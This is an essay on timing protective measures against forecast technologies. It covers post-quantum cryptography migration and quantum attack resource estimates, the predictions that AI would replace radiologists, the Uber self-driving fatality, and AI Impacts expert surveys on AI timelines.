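Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), the changeover to new encryption takes 5 years (y), and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in 8 years (z). Then x + y exceeds z by seven years, and an attacker who keeps copies can read seven years of traffic while it is still sensitive. That period starts with messages sent two years ago, which stop being sensitive just as the machine arrives, and ends with those sent on the last day of the changeover, which must stay secret until year 15.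 Even an instant changeover would not protect the messages of the past two years, because the attacker may already have them.

Suppose a milestone cuts z from 8 to 4. The exposed traffic grows from seven years' worth to eleven. The planner should be more worried, but the right course is still to start at once and protect the longest-lived secrets first, because the start-by date had already passed before the milestone.

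For signatures, x is roughly zero. With z = 8 the planner has three years of slack, and with z = 4 the work will finish one year late. Shortening the estimate by four years therefore reverses the decision on signatures but not the one on secrets. This helps explain why Google also gave new priority to authentication, which signatures provide, when it set itself a 2029 target in March 2026. A company could reasonably leave signatures until later while it thought the machine was far off, but not after moving its expected date several years closer.

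Authentication was also lagging. The internet company Cloudflare has offered post-quantum key exchange since 2022. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reported that this key exchange protected over 35% of Cloudflare's non-automated web traffic, and that a major push on authentication was only just beginning. By December 2026, the share with post-quantum encryption had reached 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

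Those figures make y look small because they cover web browsers, an easy case in which a few companies can update most of the software automatically. The move from the old Triple DES cipher to AES took 23 years, according to NIST, the American standards institute, as quoted in publicity from the security vendor Qryptonic (2025). Hardware can take just as long to change. Many devices check their software against a key built in at the factory, and often nobody can change that key afterwards. For such a device, y is the time it stays in use, so one bought in 2026 with a fifteen-year life will still accept the old signatures in 2041.

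### How large a machine it would take

The remaining number, z, depends on how big the machine has to be and how soon somebody can build it. Quantum computers store information in qubits, in which errors occur constantly. Engineers have to combine many physical qubits, often hundreds, to get one reliable "logical" qubit. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are elementary operations that take many resources to carry out reliably.

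*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA with the common key length of 2,048 bits would take 20 million physical qubits. It assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions and reduced the estimate to less than one million qubits, but with a longer running time of up to a week.

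The reduction came from three changes. First, Gidney adapted a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that does the arithmetic on remainders after division by many small primes and keeps only the leading digits of the answer. The computer then never has to hold a full 2,048-bit result, so it needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of about 6,200. The original method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. Second, storing idle logical qubits more densely cut the number of physical qubits needed for each from 1,352 to 430. Third, Gidney used a less resource-intensive way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. The resulting estimate was 897,864 physical qubits and just under five days, which Gidney rounded up for safety.

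Elliptic curves are an easier target, because their keys are much shorter for the same security against ordinary computers. On 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* Google's estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit curve in a few minutes. This was about one-twentieth of the number of qubits in the earlier estimate. Google withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they exist, so that others could check the claim without learning how to carry out the attack.

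A paper with the same date, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, cut the number much further by assuming a different machine. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the start-up Oratomic, based their design on neutral atoms that lasers hold in place and move. Because the lasers can bring distant atoms together, the machine can use error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits far more tightly than a flat grid allows. But atoms are slower to work with, so the design allows a thousandth of a second for each round of error checking, while the superconducting estimates allow a millionth. In October the French company Alice & Bob published an estimate for "cat qubits", a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error in the hardware itself.

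| Published | Target | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | under 1 million | under a week |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Superconducting | under 500,000 | a few minutes |
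| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | about 26,000 | 10 days |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
| October 2026 | 256-bit curve | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes |

The first two rows are the only ones that differ solely in the algorithm. The drop from 20 million qubits in 2019 to 12,000 in 2026 also reflects changes in the target, the hardware and the running time. A neutral-atom machine with roughly 12,000 qubits would need decades to break RSA-2048.

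The later estimates also use a small number of very good qubits instead of a large number of ordinary ones. Alice & Bob's figure assumes qubits that go 100 years without one type of error. The company has reported qubits that last 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With qubits that last about an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 of them, twice as many as under the 100-year assumption.

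Two papers in November aimed to reduce the gate count instead. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for circuits with fewer gates than the 2.7 billion in the 2019 design. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) found further savings of the same sort.

### The hardware that exists, and what experts expect

No existing machine comes close to any row of the table. Cain and colleagues put the record for error-corrected computation with neutral atoms at about 500 qubits. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but did not compute with them. According to Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, IBM has a chip with 1,121 qubits and a target of 100,000 by 2033, and Quantinuum aims for a fully fault-tolerant machine in 2029. Both targets are company plans, and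 companies that need investors have reason to be optimistic.

Independent assessments have generally been more cautious. The American National Academies judged in a consensus report that RSA-2048 would be safe for the following decade. In 2021 the Global Risk Institute in Toronto surveyed 46 experts, and 28 of them thought a machine able to break current encryption was at least likely within 15 years, or by 2036, according to Light Reading's *Telecom needs to get ready for quantum computing, report warns*. The institute has repeated the survey, and by 2025 its experts gave higher odds of such a machine within ten years than earlier panels had. Some of the increase may come from changes in the panel's membership from year to year.

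### Whether a cheaper algorithm counts as much as a better machine

A quantum computer can break an encryption scheme once the best hardware is as large as the attack requires. That date can move forward because a better algorithm reduces the size required or because better engineering makes larger machines possible. These two advances are different kinds of evidence about the date.

Gidney's paper lowers the estimated requirement from 20 million qubits to one million, a drop of a little over four doublings. If the number of usable qubits doubles every year, this brings the date forward by about four years. If it doubles every two years, the date moves by almost nine. If engineers get stuck at a few thousand qubits, the paper makes no difference. How much the forecast should change therefore depends on how fast the number of usable qubits grows, and a better algorithm is not evidence about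 that. A working machine with twice as many good qubits is evidence about the growth rate, and about whether a large enough machine can be built at all.

Forecasters should also have expected much of the improvement. According to Cain and colleagues, the estimated number of qubits fell by five orders of magnitude in two decades. At that pace, it would fall about thirtyfold in six years, and Gidney's estimate fell twentyfold. The comparison is rough, since the long trend mixes targets and hardware and includes Cain and colleagues' own result. A planner who had allowed for the trend in 2019 had little reason to change z in 2025, while one who had treated 20 million qubits as a fixed requirement had to change it to correct a mistake made in 2019.

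In one respect, algorithms should worry planners more than hardware does. A new algorithm can make every future quantum computer more dangerous as soon as someone finds it, and the finder may not disclose it. A government could keep a better circuit secret, whereas it would struggle to hide the construction of a million-qubit computer.

Sceptics think the estimates are far ahead of actual progress. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes quantum computing as far from being a reality and its threat to encryption as only theoretical. Experiments give this view some support, because the best-known demonstrations of Shor's method have factored numbers like 15 and 21. If a machine able to break encryption were near, one might expect experiments to have factored steadily larger numbers by now.

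Waiting for a quantum computer to break a smaller key before replacing encryption is risky, because progress probably won't look steady. Until error correction works at scale, a quantum computer can factor almost nothing, and once it does work, larger keys are not much harder to break than smaller ones. Gidney estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion gates, while a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion gates. An organisation that waited for the first broken 1,024-bit key might get a year or two of warning, but replacing its encryption would take five years or more. The quality and number of logical qubits are a better trigger.

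Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030 either, but he supports phasing out the vulnerable systems from that year because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

### The deadlines move forward

In 2022 the American government aimed to finish switching to post-quantum encryption by 2035. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that date for national security systems, in line with a memorandum from President Biden. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Its draft report IR 8547, released the same year, proposed discouraging the old public-key systems after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035.

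Mosca's inequality shows how much these dates depend on an assumption about when quantum computers will arrive. An agency that sends its last message under the old encryption in 2035, and needs it to stay secret for ten years, is assuming that nobody will have a quantum computer that can break that encryption before 2045, which the experts of 2021 would not have assumed.

Google's target was 2029, six years earlier than the federal one. Babbush and Neven attribute it to quantum computers "getting closer to reality". In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give its deadlines as 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for everything else. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* attributes the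 same dates to a White House budget office memo from that month. Some later reports wrongly said that the whole federal deadline had moved to 2030. NIST issued the final version of IR 8547 in October.

This schedule protects secrets a year before signatures, as expected from the value of x. Google's emphasis on authentication is consistent with this order, because a company that has already converted most of its key exchange can move on to signatures.

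National security systems have a tighter timetable. New commercial equipment must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that cannot run them are due to be removed by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. The purchasing rule is probably the most valuable of all these deadlines, because requiring the right chip in a new device costs far less than replacing the device later. Britain's timetable is slower, with plans due by 2028 and completion by 2035.

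### Moving too early: SIKE and Rainbow

Mosca's inequality leaves out the danger that the new encryption may turn out to be weaker than the old. RSA has withstood attack by ordinary computers since the 1970s. Its replacements are younger, and fewer people have tried to break them.

Two candidates failed in 2022, late in NIST's selection process. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures. In February Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, had just advanced to a further round of study in July when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had already replaced RSA with SIKE alone, to protect its secrets from future quantum computers, would have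 exposed them to anyone with a PC.

Hybrid encryption is the usual protection against a new encryption method being broken. The two computers exchange keys by both an old method and a new one and combine the results, so an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE this way on real web traffic in 2019, and the elliptic curve they paired it with still protected the traffic after SIKE was broken.

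Suppose there is a 30% chance that a quantum computer breaks the old encryption while the data still matters, and a 5% chance that somebody breaks the new scheme in that time. A hybrid of the two fails only if both are broken, which has a probability of 1.5% if the two events are independent and at most 5% if they are not. Patton and Schwabe give 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM, NIST's new standard, and 64 bytes for one with an elliptic curve, so keeping the old method as well adds less than 3% to the data exchanged.

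In June 2026, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein complained on his cr.yp.to blog about proposals to throw away a "broadly deployed low-cost mitigation" in the use of ML-KEM. The mitigation is a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with older elliptic-curve cryptography. It is hard to see a good reason to drop hybrids while the new schemes are still young. Once a quantum computer can break the elliptic curve, however, a hybrid's security will depend entirely on the new scheme.

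### Anthropic's lattice papers

The new half is mostly lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the security comes from the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for signatures, use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

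Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already helped find an attack on one lattice scheme, HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. Anthropic disclosed the attack in July 2026. It effectively halved the length of the secret key, according to the security company Keyfactor, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most important describes a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than for any earlier method. At the sizes in use, it is far slower than the known attacks, which are themselves infeasible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, had been studying the results since 16 November and called the number of operations "galactic".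 IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

The standards also increase security in a way that doesn't help the attack. A structured lattice consists of blocks, and the new algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each block. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks for more security.

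Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and called it "a limited signal" that someone might find real weaknesses later. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the statement. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a cryptocurrency executive's description of the papers. That description is fair for the immediate danger, but it leaves out how attacks develop. The review group expects somebody to improve this attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever reach the sizes in use.

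The reviewers advised organisations not to wait for something more solid, because waiting means staying with RSA and elliptic curves. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 6.5 billion gates, or roughly 2^33, on Gidney's estimate. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 2^26. Even a huge improvement to an attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations would leave the new standards harder to break than the systems they replace. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Daniele Micciancio, one of the reviewers, made the same point to Fortune.

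The papers should change how organisations move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports the group's advice to use the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that can switch schemes quickly. The group also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if they are less efficient.

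Replaceable algorithms shorten y, the time a migration takes, for every later change. A company that can switch its signatures within a year would still be in time if z, the time until a quantum computer can break the current ones, fell to four years or even two. Switching quickly does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. Only hybrid encryption at the time of sending can protect those.

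### The NSA's call of 2 December

Rumours had meanwhile been spreading that an AI company had broken RSA itself. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog, which he later struck out, that he had heard many such rumours. Elon Musk repeated one on 28 November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how the rumours grew while the companies kept silent. Anthropic's papers did not concern RSA, and for two days the alarm seemed unfounded.

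On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the call within hours.

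The agencies did not say what the discoveries were, and Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether they included Anthropic's lattice work. The discoveries probably included something besides that work. After the lattice papers were public, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something", that it was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details (quoted in ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

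The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports two guesses by the investor Nic Carter about the reason for the NSA's guidance. Either a laboratory has found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA is worried about lattice-based cryptography. The second guess fits badly with the guidance, which still directs everyone to the lattice standards. The first fits better, but only if the speed-up is modest. The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought factoring had become easy. It also tells operators to remove several unapproved methods that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but it does not say that anyone has weakened them.

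The rule on new purchases partly explains the timing, since it was due to take effect on 1 January and an agency might well send a reminder a month before. But a reminder would not normally mention secret discoveries, so the call is still some evidence of a new danger. Outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is, because its strength depends on details the agencies have kept back. As of 3 December, the companies had not released them either.

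An operator can act sensibly without knowing which kind of cryptography will prove weak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the first items on the NSA's list are to find out where the organisation uses vulnerable cryptography, to put quantum-resistant signatures into firmware, and to write the new requirements into contracts. The inventory is useful whether the weakness is in RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. The firmware is harder to get right, because a signature scheme fixed in hardware cannot be replaced if a later discovery shows that it is weak.

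## Driverless cars and AI in radiology

The forecasts about Soviet missiles and quantum computers led people to add protection sooner than they had planned. A forecast that a technology will arrive soon can also lead people to remove protection, if the technology is meant to replace it. In 2016 many experts expected that within about five years AI would replace two human safeguards, the radiologist who examines scans for signs of disease and the driver who watches the road.

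### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. Their neural network got about 15% wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best programs made fewer mistakes than a person who had taken the same test. Reading a medical scan looked like much the same task.

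Hinton told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). In an interview that a reader copied to the forum of the radiology site AuntMinnie (2017), he added that it might take ten years. His prediction was therefore for 2021, or 2026 at the latest. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and that neither objected.

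Supporting evidence came soon after, in 2017, when a free program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet demand for radiologists kept rising. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Mousa's figures, quoted in Inside Story. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of her article, adds that regulators had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology but only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

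According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If his forecast is read that way, CheXNet could almost count as an early success. But Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice, and the narrower reading doesn't support the advice. Radiologists spend only 36% of their working time interpreting images, so a program that read every scan perfectly would leave most of the job undone.

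### What following the advice would have meant for patients

An American radiologist spends four years in medical school and five more in hospital training. A doctor writing in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton gave his advice, and eight years later was only in the second year of residency.

If American hospitals had stopped taking new radiology trainees in 2017, those already in training would have kept qualifying until 2021, so the policy would have looked harmless for the whole five years that Hinton had named. After that, nobody new would have qualified until 2027, even if hospitals had reversed the policy at the start of 2022. At roughly 1,100 trainees a year, the country would now be short of 5,500 radiologists, about 15% of the 37,000 or so in practice. If hospitals had waited until the ten-year date to reverse it, they would have no new radiologists until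 2032, and the shortage would grow to about 30%.

AI could have filled some of this gap. One tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. If AI had doubled the speed of reading every kind of scan, which nothing available today comes close to doing, it would have freed 18% of radiologists' time, just enough to make up for the five missing years of trainees.

Patients already wait too long for scan results, even though hospitals ignored the advice. In Pittsburgh, some wait four to six weeks for a radiologist to read their scan, according to CBS News' *Why patients are waiting anxiously as medical imaging results take weeks*. One patient, a doctor with Crohn's disease, waited five weeks, and in that time his flare-up tore a hole in his bowel. He believes an earlier reading could have kept him out of hospital.

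If Hinton had been right, each year of ignoring him would have produced about 1,100 surplus radiologists. That would have been a waste, but these qualified doctors could have moved to other work. A shortage of radiologists takes at least five years to repair, and patients are harmed in the meantime. Hospitals were therefore right to keep training radiologists, even if they thought Hinton was probably correct.

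### From desert races to promised dates

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best vehicle went about seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six completed a race through the streets of a disused air base, among cars with human drivers. Google hired several of the engineers and began testing on public roads in 2009. By August 2012, it reported that its cars had driven 300,000 miles without an accident while the computer was driving.

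Company heads soon began to name dates.

| Forecast | Due | In service by then | In service in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars | 2017 | Trial rides near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel | Waymo's public service in 14 cities |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | None from Ford | None from Ford, but Tesla's Cybercab has neither |
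| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars | 2021 | A few pilot services with safety drivers | Waymo's entire service is about 3% the size of Lyft's |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None | About 1,300 |

Brin came closest. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company now provides more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the number of cities it serves at 14, though other sources give 13 or 15.

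Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. The figure of 1,300 vehicles is a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas alone by mid-November, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla also hasn't made clear how many of its 10 million miles had a supervisor on board.

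### Uber removes the second operator

Some public officials prepared for driverless cars by making them easier to test. In August 2015 Arizona's governor issued an order that let companies test automated vehicles without applying to the state. California required a permit, which Uber refused to get in December 2016. California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in San Francisco, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, published guidance in 2016 and updated it in each of the next two years, but companies didn't have to follow it.

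Uber's test cars at first carried two employees. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that having one person per car allowed it to run more test vehicles. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other.

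On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) says the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time it changed the label. It could not predict that she would cross the road, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had, however, used motorised dummies to train its human operators to watch for such pedestrians.

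The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB judged her distraction the probable cause of the crash and found that she could probably have avoided it or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators weakly and failing to guard against their losing concentration while the car drove itself. Uber had reason to expect such lapses, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos. The investigators found that switching off Volvo's system had removed one layer of protection and that dropping the second operator had removed another, while giving the remaining operator more to do. They also faulted Arizona's oversight.

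Press reports after the crash described a team under pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018. This would explain the hurry, but it doesn't prove that Uber removed the second operator to meet the launch date. Uber reduced its human supervision while the software still needed it. When the company resumed testing that December, it had put two people back in each car, made the Volvo system work alongside its own, and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In a simulation of the crash, its new software braked more than four seconds before impact.

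### Passing a test and being reliable

DARPA's driverless-car courses had no pedestrians, and CheXNet was tested for one disease on X-rays from the same source as its training data. These results showed that a machine could do the task under test conditions, but people took them as evidence that it would soon be reliable everywhere. They should have applied Bayes' rule and asked how likely the same results would be if reliable service were still fifteen years away. The results would still be quite likely, because a working prototype has to come long before a dependable product.

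Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a great deal of driving to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 270 million miles without killing anyone, so a company would need to drive roughly that far without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars were safer. Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles by 2012, about a thousandth of that distance. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips mostly tested the same streets again.

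Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own figures, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software has kept changing, so the older miles may not show how safe the current cars are.

Good averages can also hide a fault that every car shares. According to American Bazaar (2026), Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway at least 13 times in April and May 2026, because they either missed the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, and gradually restored the service from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to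 get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide. No one was injured, but a fault in shared software can put every car in the fleet in the same kind of danger, while a human driver who misreads a sign endangers only one construction site.

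AI in radiology has a similar weakness, as models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals other than the ones they were trained for. Even a good model may create work, because somebody has to check all its warnings. Suppose a program finds 95% of the cases of a disease, wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It will flag 95 of the ill and 495 of the healthy, so about five in six of its warnings will be false. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiology down for this reason.

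The forecasts also left out liability. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A car with nobody at the wheel has no operator to blame, so a company that removes the driver has to be ready to answer for crashes itself. In medicine, according to Mousa, regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover models that work without a radiologist. Even if a model's test scores improve, hospitals have good reason to keep having a doctor sign the report until it is clear who pays when the model is wrong.

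### Late is different from wrong

Defenders of these forecasts say the direction was right, and for driverless cars the evidence is strong. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 500,000 by early 2026. Kothari notes that Waymo's first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. The technology was delayed, but it is now spreading. Growth may have slowed since, because Waymo was still giving the same round figure in November, but a service of that size is clearly no longer an experiment.

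The argument is a good answer to people who took the missed dates as proof that driverless cars would never work. Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, in October 2022. Nineteen months later, Waymo was providing 50,000 paid trips a week. A missed date should move the forecast later, but it is much weaker evidence that the service will never arrive.

But a forecast can be right about the direction of progress and still lead people to remove a safeguard too early. Radiology training and the second operator in Uber's cars were still needed on the dates when the forecasts implied they could go, and would have been needed then even if the technology had arrived five years later. Removal should depend on how the technology performs in actual use. California is now taking this approach with its ban on Waymo's freeway service. The ban has no end date, and Kelety (2026),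 in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that it will stay until Waymo shows the state that it has corrected the faults. Since an earlier correction failed within months, the state would be wise to ask for evidence from freeways with real construction zones, with a trained driver still at the wheel.

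## Forecasts of AI progress and how they scored

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI experts when machines would match people at everything. It wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. It has since repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. The four sets of answers show how far AI researchers moved their timelines as AI improved, and the dates for some of their shorter-range predictions have now passed.

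### How far the researchers' dates moved

The surveys' main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also asked when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the respondents, taken together, gave each a 50% chance of happening.

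| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed, although OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in those years. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and by October 2023 the forecast date was 13 years earlier. By the end of 2024 it was another five years earlier.

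ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the big jump, but the sample also changed in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the only attempt to ask the same people twice, a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could easily have been chance. New respondents in 2019 said 2060. The table omits the 2019 survey because it changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out.

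Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey, reports that AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting them. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

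The early part of the distribution often matters more than the median for deciding when to start a safety measure, and it moved much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, while the median moved 13 years. So in 2023, researchers as a group gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving within four years. A planner whose measure took four years, and who wanted to start once the chance of finishing late reached 10%, should have started immediately, even though the median was still 24 years away.

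### Why the wording changes the answer by decades

In 2024 the forecast date for when every occupation could be fully automated was 56 years later than the date for every task (HLMI), a gap three times as large as the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. The occupation date should be no later than the task date, because an occupation is a collection of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

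AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. Those asked about occupations had first answered questions about several particular jobs, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The surveys' organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had never worked out a view. Someone who works on computer vision may have no model of when AI will do everything, and so makes up an answer that a small change of wording can easily alter.

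Asking for a probability instead of a year has a similar effect. In 2016, researchers who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% typically said in 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%.

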